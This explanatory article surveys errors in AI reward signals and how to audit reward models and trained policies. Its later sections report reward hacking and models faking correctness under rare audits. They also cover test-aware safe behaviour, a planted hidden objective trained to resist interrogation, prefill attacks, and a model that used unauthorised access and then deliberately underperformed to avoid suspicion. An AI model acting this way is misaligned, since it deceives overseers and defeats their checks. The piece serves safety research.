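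Synthetic text can also help. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion parameters for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025). With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third model-rephrased web text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same error five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary text alone. Training only on model-written textbooks gave notably worse results. Rephrasing keeps much of the information in the original, which may explain the difference. The researchers tested only one round of training on synthetic data, not whether errors grow over generations.

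*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of the web pages a crawler could reach in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. That share had been growing by about eight percentage points a year since early 2025. The share was 27.5% on the least connected sites and 11.6% on the most connected, so a developer who favours well-linked sites will collect less AI text.

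These conditions resemble accumulation more than replacement, because older archives still exist, people continue to write, and many of the pages mix human and AI text. Models therefore seem unlikely to decline steadily until they are useless if developers keep their real data. The loss of rare facts and minority styles is harder to rule out, because a model's average error can stay low while its knowledge of uncommon subjects gets worse.

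### AI judges and the models they score

When one language model writes and another scores the result, the writer can come to produce what the scorer overrates. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He, Bowman and Feng, 2024) documents a case in which one model repeatedly revised essays using a second model's ratings and suggestions. The second model's ratings improved over the rounds, while quality according to human readers stagnated or fell. Neither model was trained during the process, so the drift came entirely from the feedback in their conversation.

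Similarly, the prompt revision that Wahi describes pleased the AI judge without making the system better at finding defects. A separate measure also exposed this problem, but it measured success at the task rather than human opinion.

In both cases the output drifted towards what the judge overrated, but the judge did not get worse, so the possible damage was limited to what that judge would accept. The loop would be more dangerous if developers also trained the judge on answers it had approved. A preference for certain vocabulary, for example, could put more of that vocabulary into the judge's training data, which could strengthen the preference. To show that this had happened, researchers would need people to rate the answers in every round.

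### Skinner's pigeons

In 1948, the psychologist B. F. Skinner proposed an example of a self-reinforcing error in animals. He gave hungry pigeons food at regular intervals, regardless of what they did. Six of the eight birds developed a distinct habit. One turned anticlockwise between feedings, and another repeatedly pushed its head into a corner of the cage.

Skinner called this behaviour a kind of superstition and explained it by accidental reward. A bird happens to be turning when food arrives, so it turns more often. It is then more likely to be turning when food next arrives, which strengthens the habit again. Skinner had set the feeder himself, so he knew that turning had no effect on it.

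John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag repeated the experiment in 1971 and recorded in more detail what the birds did at each point between feedings. Soon after food, the birds did various things, such as turning or walking along a wall. As the next feeding approached, most of them began to peck. The birds differed mainly in their earlier activities, which rarely coincided with food.

The pecking didn't fit Skinner's explanation either. Early in the experiment, some birds usually had their heads in the food opening when food arrived. Accidental reward should have strengthened that behaviour, but pecking replaced it. Staddon and Simmelhag concluded that regular feeding brings out behaviour that pigeons naturally direct at expected food, and other activities when food is unlikely. On this account, the feeding schedule keeps producing the habits without any accidental reward.

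### A prediction error that learning cannot cancel

In a standard theory of learning, the brain compares each reward with the reward it expected. The difference, called the *prediction error*, changes the expectation:

new expected value = old expected value + learning rate × prediction error

When the expectation matches the reward, the error is zero and learning stops. Signals from neurons that release dopamine seem to behave much like this error. In 2004 the neuroscientist David Redish proposed that drugs such as cocaine interfere with the process by raising dopamine directly. In a simplified form, his equation for the error is

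prediction error = the larger of (reward − expected value + drug effect) and (drug effect)

The error can therefore never fall below the drug effect, however high the expected value rises. Suppose the reward is worth 10, the drug effect is 2, and the learning rate is one half. The expected value of an ordinary reward rises to 10 and stays there. With the drug, it passes 10 at the third dose and then rises by 1 with each dose, reaching 27.5 after 20 doses. Although the drug effect stays the same size, the animal chooses the drug more often as the expected value rises, and every further dose raises the value again.

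In *blocking*, a well-known result in animal learning, an animal that has learned that a tone predicts food learns little about a light added to the tone, because it already expects the food. Redish's theory predicted that the animal would learn about the light as well when the reward is cocaine, because cocaine always leaves some prediction error.

In 2007, Leigh Panlilio, Eric Thorndike and Charles Schindler tested in rats whether cocaine produces an error signal that learning can never cancel. Rats that had already learned one cue for cocaine learned much less about an added cue than rats without that training. This effect, called blocking, also occurs with food, and it is strong evidence against such a signal. Cocaine may still distort learning in some weaker way, or only after longer use.

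### Which errors grew, and which only persisted?

| Case | Did the error reinforce itself? | What broke the loop, or could break it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patrols and crime records | Yes in simulations; nobody has followed the full loop in use | Correcting for the number of patrols; reports from residents |
| Models trained only on earlier models' text | Yes, in experiments | Keeping real data |
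| Output revised to please an AI judge | The output drifted, but the judge did not get worse | Human ratings, or a direct measure of the task |
| Skinner's pigeons | Probably not; the feeding schedule explains the habits better | Changing the feeding schedule |
| Redish's model of cocaine | Yes in the model, but rats did not learn as it predicted | An expectation that can catch up with the reward |

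The best evidence of self-reinforcing errors comes from laboratory training runs in which models learned from their own majority votes, or in which each model learned only from its predecessor's text. In both kinds of run, researchers could watch the error grow and compare the results with answer keys or real text. They had also removed the outside information that would normally limit the growth.

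Deployed systems usually receive some outside information, which makes runaway errors less likely but also makes a feedback loop harder to recognise. In the case of the GPT-4o update, for example, users' approval probably helped make the model more sycophantic, and the more sycophantic model might then have earned still more approval. But OpenAI withdrew the update within days, before it could train another version on the new ratings, so the episode is evidence of a biased training signal but not of an error that grew from one round to the next.

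## How can a reward signal be checked for errors?

Checking a reward signal for errors requires evidence from another source, such as an encyclopedia entry, the result of running a program, or the judgement of an expert who hasn't seen the scores. The scores alone aren't enough, because each one combines an answer's true value with the evaluator's mistake.

Independent evidence can be wrong or incomplete too. Wahi advises researchers to state what their independent test measures instead of treating its results as the truth.

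### Changing one feature at a time

In a paired test of a reward model, an auditor takes one question, writes two answers that differ in a single feature, and compares their scores. For example, both answers might say that the Berlin Wall fell in 1989, one in plain text and one with headings. If the feature does not affect quality, the scores should be about equal.

*One Bias After Another* applied such tests to five public reward models. To test whether length affected the scores, the researchers collected three answers to each of several school mathematics problems, namely a correct answer, a wrong answer of similar length, and a padded version of the correct answer nearly three times as long. Padding should not affect how often a reward model picks the correct answer over the wrong one. The oldest of the five models favoured padded answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried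 to remove that preference, sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

Hedging had a larger effect. When the correct answer began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. When both answers were wrong, all five models gave a higher score to the one without the hedge. A policy trained on such scores would learn to sound certain whether or not it was right.

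Rewriting an answer to add one feature may change other things too. To control for this, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses a language model to add the feature to each answer, then to remove it from the result, so that both versions compared are rewrites. People also judge 100 pairs for each feature, because a reward model's preference for technical jargon, for example, is an error only if people don't share it. The study reports how often the reward model picks the version with more of the feature (the skew rate) and how far its choices depart from those of the human majority (the miscalibration rate). The second measure suits matters of style, but it would not expose a preference for flattery that the human majority shared.

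### What do reward-model benchmarks measure?

Paired tests check for one suspected fault at a time, while benchmarks measure how often a reward model picks the better answer overall. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), one of the most detailed benchmarks, has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. In most of the benchmark, the reward model scores four answers and passes if the only correct one gets the highest score, so guessing would earn 25%. Five sets of questions cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic. A sixth contains questions with several right answers. If the prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, for example, the reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong answer without strongly preferring red to green. The best reward model at publication averaged 84.1% overall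 but scored only 66.3% on precise instructions.

Malik and colleagues also tested whether these scores predict how useful a reward model is. They do for best-of-16 selection, where the correlation between the benchmark score and average performance on seven other tests was 0.87 across 113 reward models. The scores were a much weaker guide for reinforcement learning. In training runs with 17 reward models, those that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies, and some of the top scorers produced worse ones. The main reason seems to be that these reward models had a different base model from the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

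Later benchmarks are designed to predict training results better. *R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The share of correct verdicts predicted the results of RLHF only weakly, but a score that also checked the reasoning correlated at 0.947 with those results on one benchmark. This makes sense because a reward model that reaches the right verdict for a bad reason may fail once the policy's answers change. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models judge answers for individual users, also reports better predictions than other benchmarks, for both best-of-N and reinforcement learning. However, a policy can suit its users better without becoming more accurate.

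The benchmarks' labels can also favour superficial features. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench 2 for features that predict which answer counts as correct. Headings were predictive on factual questions, and a teacherly opening was predictive on mathematics questions. In the safety set, an answer that refused apologetically was always the correct one. This is partly by design, since each safety question pairs one answer that declines the request with three that comply. But a reward model that simply gave apologies higher scores would do well on this set.

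### Searching for unknown biases

Auditors can run paired tests only for faults they have thought of. They can find others by looking at the answers a reward model scores highest and lowest. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten leading reward models to score every possible one-token answer (about 128,000 or 256,000, depending on the model) to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One model scored "freedom" highest, while another from the same developer scored "LOVE" highest. The first model also put "homosexuals" among its very lowest answers, alongside fragments of computer code. Christian and colleagues suspect that words for minority groups appear disproportionately in the unsafe answers that raters reject, so reward models learn to give the words themselves low scores.

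They then compared the models' rankings of about 7,500 people, things and ideas with rankings from a website where visitors choose between pairs. The visitors placed "Black people" around 203rd, while the models placed it 6,591st on average. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the models' rankings scored an average of 0.29 against the visitors' rankings and 0.55 against one another. The website's visitors are not a representative sample, and they answered a slightly different question. Still, the figures suggest that reward models share errors, so a second reward model is a poor substitute for independent evidence. The exhaustive search also works only for very short answers, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens already allows about 16 billion two-token answers.

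Biases can also be visible in the preference data before anyone trains a reward model. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, analysed the differences between paired answers in seven datasets using a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that breaks data into a small number of recognisable features. They had a language model describe each feature, then estimated how much the feature changed an answer's chance of winning, with length held constant. In votes from Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered that chance by 31 percentage points, while formatting such as headings and bold text raised it by 19. Among the HH-RLHF crowdworkers, by contrast, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered an answer's chance by 14 points. Relabelling the harmful examples in the Arena data raised the safety score on RewardBench 2 by 37% without lowering overall performance.

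The features captured about two-thirds of what a full reward model could predict about people's choices. But Movva and colleagues had removed questions with objectively correct answers, so their results provide little evidence about whether raters reward falsehoods. *From Preference Data to Personalization* addresses this by labelling each user's claim as valid, invalid or something in between, and it also records how much is at stake. In Chatbot Arena, the margin in favour of the more validating answer rose from 7.8 points when little was at stake to 16.3 when a lot was. In HH-RLHF, it fell from 12.5 to 2.9. The study recommends checking each kind of claim separately and reweighting the data, so that agreement is not rewarded most where users need correcting.

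A third place to look is inside the reward model, which turns each answer into a long list of numbers before computing a score. *One Bias After Another* averaged these lists for long answers and for short ones, and took the difference as the model's direction for length. It then removed that direction from every answer's list before the score was computed. In the oldest model, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.611 to 0.067 on answers from RewardBench 2, which the researchers had not used to find the direction. Average accuracy across the five models fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

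The same operation can remove useful information. The researchers labelled answers as having low, medium or high confidence and measured how strongly each reward model's preferred label correlated with the answer's correctness. Removing the directions for confidence raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. As described earlier, this kind of removal failed entirely for agreement with users.

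Researchers would look for a direction for length only if they already suspected that length affects the reward. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) instead splits a reward model's internal activity into many features and has GPT-4o describe what activates them. One feature associated with human approval responds to ethical themes such as privacy, and another to structured calculation. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generates explanations for a reward model's choices and keeps those that hold up when the answers are altered. Using 50 pairs of answers, it identified six ways a policy might exploit one reward model. Further training on data built around such weaknesses made three reward models more resistant to superficial cues. These descriptions show what a reward model responds to, but someone still has to decide whether it is a mistake to reward it.

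### How many answers should people check?

The most direct audit is to have someone with reliable information check a random sample of the answers that a grader has accepted. Suppose 2% of them are wrong. The chance that 150 randomly chosen answers are all right is 0.98 multiplied by itself 150 times, or about 5%. Checking 150 answers will therefore find at least one error with 95% probability. The number of checks needed is roughly 3 divided by the error rate:

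| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | Checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If a sample of 150 contains no errors, the error rate is probably below 2%, but not necessarily zero. Three errors would suggest a rate of 2%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.4% to 5.7%. Rejected answers need a sample of their own, because many automatic checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers.

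This calculation holds only if the checkers make no mistakes. After RLHF with the task-specific reward model, Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted 65% of wrong answers. If the checkers here missed errors at the same rate, only 0.7% of checks would reveal an error, and the chance of finding at least one in 150 checks would drop from 95% to 65%.

Random checks are also likely to miss the errors that do the most harm in training. Suppose one answer in 1,000 has a flaw that earns it two points more than any other answer. A random sample of 150 would miss the flaw 86% of the time. But at β = 4, full optimisation multiplies the odds of flawed answers by about 3,000, so they make up 75% of the policy's answers. If the developer instead scored 10,000 answers from the original policy and checked the ten highest, nearly all ten would have the flaw.

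Developers should mostly check the highest-scoring answers, but also check a smaller random sample to estimate the overall error rate and find good answers that score too low. They also need to repeat the checks during training, because as the policy changes, it produces answers that were too rare to appear in the first sample.

### Choosing which answers to label

Expert labels are expensive, so a developer may afford only a few. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, ask which answers to label. In their set-up, a cheap AI judge stands in for a costly true reward, such as a physician's review. The developer obtains true labels for some answers, uses them to correct the judge (*recalibration*), and then trains the policy against the corrected judge. Developers usually label typical answers from the current model, but these rarely include the ones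 that the judge badly overrates.

They prove a limit on how much the developer loses by training against the corrected judge instead of the true reward:

loss ≤ (β/2) × coverage factor × remaining error

The remaining error is the variance of the difference between the corrected judge and the true reward, measured on the kind of answers chosen for labelling. The coverage factor is large if training could make some answer common that the labelled sample almost never includes. To keep this factor small, *envelope sampling* finds the highest probability each answer could reach after training on any reward reasonably close to the judge's, then samples answers in proportion to those probabilities. In practice, the developer can expose the judge's mistakes before the real training by first training a trial model against the uncorrected judge, then drawing answers from it and keeping the less probable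 ones more often.

A controlled test applied this to sycophancy. A language model had to choose between the correct answer to a trivia question and a wrong answer that the user said they believed. The researchers told the AI judge to reward agreement with the user. They then calculated the effect of training at β = 4, replacing the judge's score with the true score wherever they had a label.

| Reward | Wrong answers |
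| --- | --- |
| None (before training) | 3.1% |
| Uncorrected judge | 37.7% |
| Judge corrected with 256 labels on typical answers | More than 33% |
| Judge corrected with 256 labels from envelope sampling | 2.1% |

The model's typical answers were right 97% of the time, so labels on them rarely corrected the judge's high scores for wrong answers. In the envelope sample, half of the answers were wrong. This agrees with the simulated laboratory described earlier, where a few observations in the right region corrected a ranking that random observations had not changed.

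The test was small and artificial, though. It used 256 labels, many of them repeats, when 116 would have covered every possible answer once. Each label corrected only the answer it was attached to, so the test isolates the effect of choosing answers well but doesn't show that a few labels can correct a judge on new questions.

A second experiment did require the correction to generalise. A small model wrote clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations, and an AI judge scored them for completeness. The judge overrated notes with invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure that nobody had mentioned. Another model rewrote the judge's marking scheme after seeing eight labelled notes. When those were typical notes, training raised the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs from 1.6% to 19.8%. When they came from envelope sampling, the share fell to 1.0%. Overall quality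 rose only from 0.651 to 0.658 on a scale from 0 to 1 with envelope sampling, so the main benefit was avoiding harm. The "true" labels came from GPT-5.6 Terra, not from physicians.

The mathematical guarantee also assumes that the true reward is close to the judge's. Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that a developer usually can't verify this. If the judge is wrong in a way nobody allowed for, the envelope may leave out the answers that matter.

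### Audits that count towards the reward

Some developers may use audits to discourage dishonesty during training as well as to measure it. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes an experiment called audited self-grading. Models answered questions and reported whether their answers were correct, and their reward depended on that report. When audits were infrequent, the models learned to report that their answers were correct whether or not they were. The first false reports happened by chance, and the reward made them more common.

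The article doesn't give the audit rates or penalties, but a simple calculation shows why frequency matters. Suppose a claim of success earns one point, an admission of failure earns nothing, and a false claim costs a penalty if an audit exposes it. The average reward for a false claim is

(1 − audit rate) − audit rate × penalty

If audits cover 5% of answers, lying earns more reward on average unless the penalty is more than 19 points. If they cover half, just over one point is enough. An auditor who sometimes misses a false claim has the same effect as a lower audit rate.

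Another of the team's experiments suggests that audits should look like ordinary use. The team gave models harmful and harmless requests in different writing styles, and the models learned to behave safely when the style suggested a test and unsafely when it didn't. IBM Research also reports that cheating often grew alongside real improvement at the task, so better performance was not evidence of honesty.

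Once audit results affect the reward, the policy is trained to satisfy the audits too, so a developer also needs checks that never influence training.

### Warning signs during training

Expert checks are too slow to run at every step, but a developer can log quicker measurements throughout training and investigate when one changes unexpectedly.

| Measurement | Warning sign | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
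| Accuracy on held-out questions with trusted answers | Falls while reward rises | Errors on subjects the questions don't cover |
| Entropy of the policy's outputs | Falls rapidly | Cheating that takes many different forms |
| Length of answers | Drifts up or down with no gain in accuracy | Faults that don't affect length, such as agreeing with a false claim |
| Score from a reward model not used in training | Stops rising while the training reward continues to rise | Biases that both reward models share |
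| KL distance from the starting policy | Grows unusually fast | Small changes that exploit a specific weakness |

The first sign is the most informative because it compares the reward with something outside it. But Wahi notes that reward hacking doesn't always produce this pattern. A policy may have exploited the evaluator from the start, or it may raise its score while its accuracy stays level. The held-out set must also be large enough. If accuracy is near 50%, a five-point change could easily be chance with 100 questions but would be unlikely to be chance with 2,500. Average accuracy can also hide a serious failure on some types of problem. Zhang and colleagues' language model lost nearly all its ability at percentages and fractions but little of its ability at other problems.

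Entropy and length are harder to interpret. Entropy falls when a policy settles on one answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. Longer answers may contain padding or better reasoning. A developer can use these measurements to decide when to look more closely, but not to determine whether the answers have become worse.

People should also read some of the answers. Lambert recalls that in 2023 Claude 2.1 refused to tell a user how to "kill" the Python processes running on a server, as if the request were violent. A reader would recognise this mistake at once, but it might not be visible in a log of average reward or length.

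### When nobody has a trusted label

All these methods need a standard that is better than the signal being audited. Such a standard is easy to find for dates and arithmetic. For advice about a family conflict or the quality of a research plan, the available standard may be another group of raters or another AI judge, and the audit will then miss any errors that this standard shares with the signal. Suppose two evaluators each miss 30% of wrong answers. If their failures are independent, only 9% of wrong answers get past both. If they miss the same answers, 30% still get past, and the second evaluator gives people false confidence without catching any more errors.

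The methods used to check reward models can have errors of their own. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) tests corrections for five known biases, including a preference for bold text, and acknowledges that the AI judges used to evaluate the results may have similar biases. In RewardBench 2, two language models label answers for factual accuracy, and an answer gets a label only if both agree. Malik and colleagues checked examples by hand, but a misconception common to both models could still enter the answer key.

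Human labels may not reflect settled opinions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that raters often answer without having a real view, form one on the spot, or understand the question differently from one another. They examined two RLHF datasets and removed the raters whose answers were least consistent. This reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. But consistent raters are not necessarily correct, so the result doesn't show which set of verdicts a developer should trust.

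An auditor can measure an evaluator's errors on questions with known answers and assume that it makes similar errors elsewhere. Most of the tests in *One Bias After Another* used such questions, and its conclusion acknowledges that many important tasks are hard to verify. The assumption is riskiest for those tasks, because an evaluator that can spot a wrong sum may not be able to spot a weak argument.

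## How can auditors find out which feedback a model has learned to follow?

To find out what a model learned from errors in its reward signal, auditors have to examine the trained model, its training data, or both. Testing the reward model isn't enough, even if it reveals every error, because two models with the same scores may have learned different things. One may have picked up a habit that scores well, while the other does whatever it predicts its grader will reward.

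### A model with a planted objective

To test whether auditors can identify a model's objective, researchers need a model whose objective they already know. Anthropic made one in 2025 for an experiment that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues describe in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They count a model as having an objective if its behaviour is consistent with pursuing that objective in many settings, including some outside its training.

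The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as overrating recipes with chocolate or penalising answers that advise seeing a doctor. They taught Claude 3.5 Haiku about these biases by synthetic document fine-tuning, the method that Højmark and colleagues later used on o3. The documents included food blogs, company memos and paper abstracts, and often cited a fictional Oxford study. After this training, the model had learned about the biases but exploited them no more than before. The researchers then trained it to exploit 47 of the 52, first with examples and then by reinforcement learning with a simulated reward model that had those biases.

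The model also began to exploit the other five, although nothing in this second stage had rewarded it for doing so. In a further test, the researchers gave it several news articles, one of which reported a new bias, such as a liking for code blocks, and asked about a different article. The model tended to apply the new bias in its answer. It was less likely to apply the preferences of other groups, such as mathematicians, when the article described those instead, so general suggestibility doesn't explain the result. Versions that had never trained on the invented documents applied the new bias much less.

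This is strong evidence that the model had learned to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, and not just 47 separate habits. At first it sometimes revealed this when asked, so the researchers also trained it to conceal its objective under hostile questioning.

### Four teams investigate

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how Anthropic had trained it. They had to explain its odd habit of ending poems with a verse about the poem itself, and list other behaviours with the same cause. A team succeeded if it attributed this habit to known reward-model biases and identified more than 90% of them.

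| Team | Access | Succeeded? | Hours with someone at work | Total researcher-hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Model weights and training data | Yes | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model weights and training data | Yes | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Model weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Yes | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | No | More than 14 | More than 70 |

The hours for the successful teams measure the time until they found the documents about reward-model biases. These documents made up one in 10,000 of the 4.5 million text sequences the teams received, so someone who read 1,000 sequences at random would have had about a 10% chance of seeing one.

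Team 1 found them with a sparse autoencoder, which approximates a model's activations (the long lists of numbers that its layers produce as it processes text) as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary:

activations ≈ strength₁ × feature₁ + strength₂ × feature₂ + …

Most of the strengths are zero for any given word. To work out what a feature represents, researchers read the training texts that activate it most strongly. Team 1's only active member entered the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the features it activated. After checking almost 200, the member found one that the planted documents activated most strongly.

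Team 2 first catalogued odd behaviour in conversation. It found a feature that was active when the model abruptly changed the subject, for instance to recommend a film, and examined similar features. It also used a *prefill attack*, in which the auditor writes the beginning of the model's answer for it to continue. Finally, the team entered a list of the behaviours it had found, and the eighth most active feature concerned reward-model biases.

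Team 3 relied on prefill attacks and keyword searches. It wrote the opening words of hundreds of answers, such as "As I plan my response, I should remember not to mention", and let the model continue. Some continuations mentioned reward models or the Oxford study. The team was about to search the training data for these terms when it found the documents by searching for Carlos Mendoza, a fictional name it had noticed elsewhere in the data. The language model that wrote the documents had reused the name. Auditors are unlikely to have this shortcut in a real audit.

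Team 4 came close at times. For example, the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10 on average. But the team identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours and never found their cause. Without training data, the team couldn't rule out that Anthropic had trained each quirk directly.

Access to data probably explains more of these results than sparse autoencoders do. Team 3 had the weights but only talked to the model, so its main advantage over Team 4 was the data, although the teams also had different members. Team 1's time of 90 minutes makes its method look faster than it typically is. Teams 1 and 2 were one team until the organisers split them, after a member in New York solved the puzzle before most of the Californian members were awake. The rest of the group had the same tools and took 11 hours.

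### Which methods worked?

Marks and colleagues later examined eight methods themselves, this time knowing the answer.

| Method | Result | Marks and colleagues' assessment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Searching the data for keywords | "AI model" worked; descriptions of biases usually failed | Unlikely to be enough alone |
| Searching the data by meaning | Team 1's sentence brought up a planted document as the 20th closest match | Could plausibly solve the task |
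| Prefill attacks | 11% of continuations of one opening mentioned RLHF or reward models | Effective, but may fail on models that are better at keeping secrets |
| Making the model write in another voice | Revealed the biases in 1.2% of conversations where it also played the user, and 11.4% of third-person descriptions | Effective, but perhaps less so if the training data never state the secret |
| Reading the features active on a prompt | Found the relevant feature from several prompts | Highly effective here |
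| Finding features that cause a behaviour | Found relevant features when the researchers altered activations strongly | Promising, but the settings may not suit other models |
| Reading the features active as the model's turn begins | 2 of 83 consistently active features concerned reward-model biases | Useful here, though the idea came from seeing such a feature |
| Adding random noise to the activations | Revealed the secret less than 1% of the time | Unlikely to be enough alone |

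The success of searching by meaning weakens the case for sparse autoencoders. The search used a small separate model, rather than the model under audit, to rank documents by their similarity to Team 1's sentence. Team 1's feature may therefore have detected this similarity rather than knowledge hidden in the model.

Sparse autoencoders succeeded in some cases where the search failed. When the researchers searched with a chocolate-laden recipe, they found ordinary recipes, but while the model processed such a recipe, features about reward-model biases were active alongside features about cooking. Altering these features also changed how likely the model was to produce the behaviour, which is evidence that they helped cause it. However, the change was sometimes in the opposite direction to what the researchers expected, and they couldn't explain why. They conclude that interpretability, the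 study of what happens inside a model, can in principle help such audits, but that showing it helps in practice would take more blind experiments.

### A replication that was harder to question

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B, a larger open model. They used the same documents but replaced reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation (DPO). The new model also exploited biases they had held out.

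After being trained to conceal its objective, the model almost never revealed it to an automated interrogator, even one that already knew the objective or could write the start of the model's answers. Having the model write as the user or in the third person also failed. These methods had worked on the original model, whose concealment training was short for technical reasons. Their failure here suggests that more thorough training can defeat several kinds of questioning at once, including kinds that weren't part of the training.

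One feature from a publicly available sparse autoencoder was active both on the planted documents and when the model exploited several different biases, such as adding needless decimal places or recommending films. This is encouraging because the autoencoder hadn't been trained on those documents, unlike the one Anthropic used in its own experiment. But in the original Llama the feature responded mostly to chemistry and other technical text, so an auditor could easily have dismissed it. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't give the model to blind teams, and they say they don't know whether the feature would have helped.

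### Comparing tools on 56 models

A single planted objective can't show which tools work in general. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests tools on 14 behaviours planted in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's interests and deference to users who are wrong. The researchers trained a separate model for each combination of behaviour, planting method (example conversations or documents describing the behaviour) and one of two kinds of training against confession, which gave 56 models. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses named the behaviour.

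| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with another model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's turns, with another model writing varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefill attacks, with another model writing varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Any of these three, with the agent writing its own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
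| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's activations, but they helped only when a second model supplied the prompts. On its own, the agent did not use plain-text continuation in two-thirds of the runs where it was available. Other tools gave the agent false leads. Models that the researchers had altered to be more honest often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

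Sparse autoencoders helped little overall but were useful in particular cases. On one model with a bias against AI regulation, they raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16, though some other tools reached 14 or 15. On a model that cheated on programming tests, they showed features about competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating.

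How the researchers trained a model affected the success rate as much as the choice of tool did. Average success was 51.3% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had weaker training against confessing it. On models that had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing, average success was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

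Sycophancy was one of the behaviours the agent often missed. With chat alone, it identified deference to mistaken users in 17 of 64 runs, compared with 41 when it could read Petri's results. Petri holds long conversations, which may give a model more chances to defer. An agent could earn full credit by reporting that a model defers to users, without finding out why, so the benchmark tests an easier task than Anthropic's experiment, in which teams had to find the cause.

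### Thoughts about graders that never reach the page

A model's written reasoning can reveal a motive that isn't apparent from its answer. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution. It had reasoned that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks", and without that reasoning the solution would have looked like an honest attempt.

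The absence of such a sentence is much weaker evidence, because a model can act on a belief without writing it down. During the reinforcement learning of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic monitored the model's activations as well as its text, and found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. But a model can be aware of a grader without seeking reward, just as a student can know that an essay will be marked and still write what they believe.

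The evidence from Claude Fable 5 is more closely tied to behaviour. Anthropic used *linear probes*, classifiers that add up activations with fixed weights, and found that the model represented tasks differently when they were easy to cheat on. This difference grew during training, as did unwritten reasoning about graders. When the researchers altered activations to suppress the representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, which suggests it was using the representation to earn reward. A fall in reward alone could also mean that the alteration had impaired the model generally, so the natural comparison is with an equally large alteration in an unrelated direction.

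Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and that probes can detect in real time. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result. A probe that detects cheating also doesn't show whether the model cheats to please a grader or out of habit.

### Turning activations into text

Researchers can use probes to look only for things they have already thought of. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a more open-ended method. One copy of a language model turns an activation into a written description, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about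 the activation.

During Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. In an automated test with a deliberately misaligned model, agents that used the method did better than agents with other tools. They could also succeed without the model's training data, which every successful team in the 2025 experiment had relied on.

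But the translator is itself trained on a proxy reward, the accuracy of the reconstruction. A description could therefore help the second copy while misleading a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the training directly rewards readable or faithful text, and they checked their main findings with other methods.

Anthropic now uses such translations as a basis for monitors that run while people use its models. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on 3 December, the company's interpretability team says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence. The team has shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

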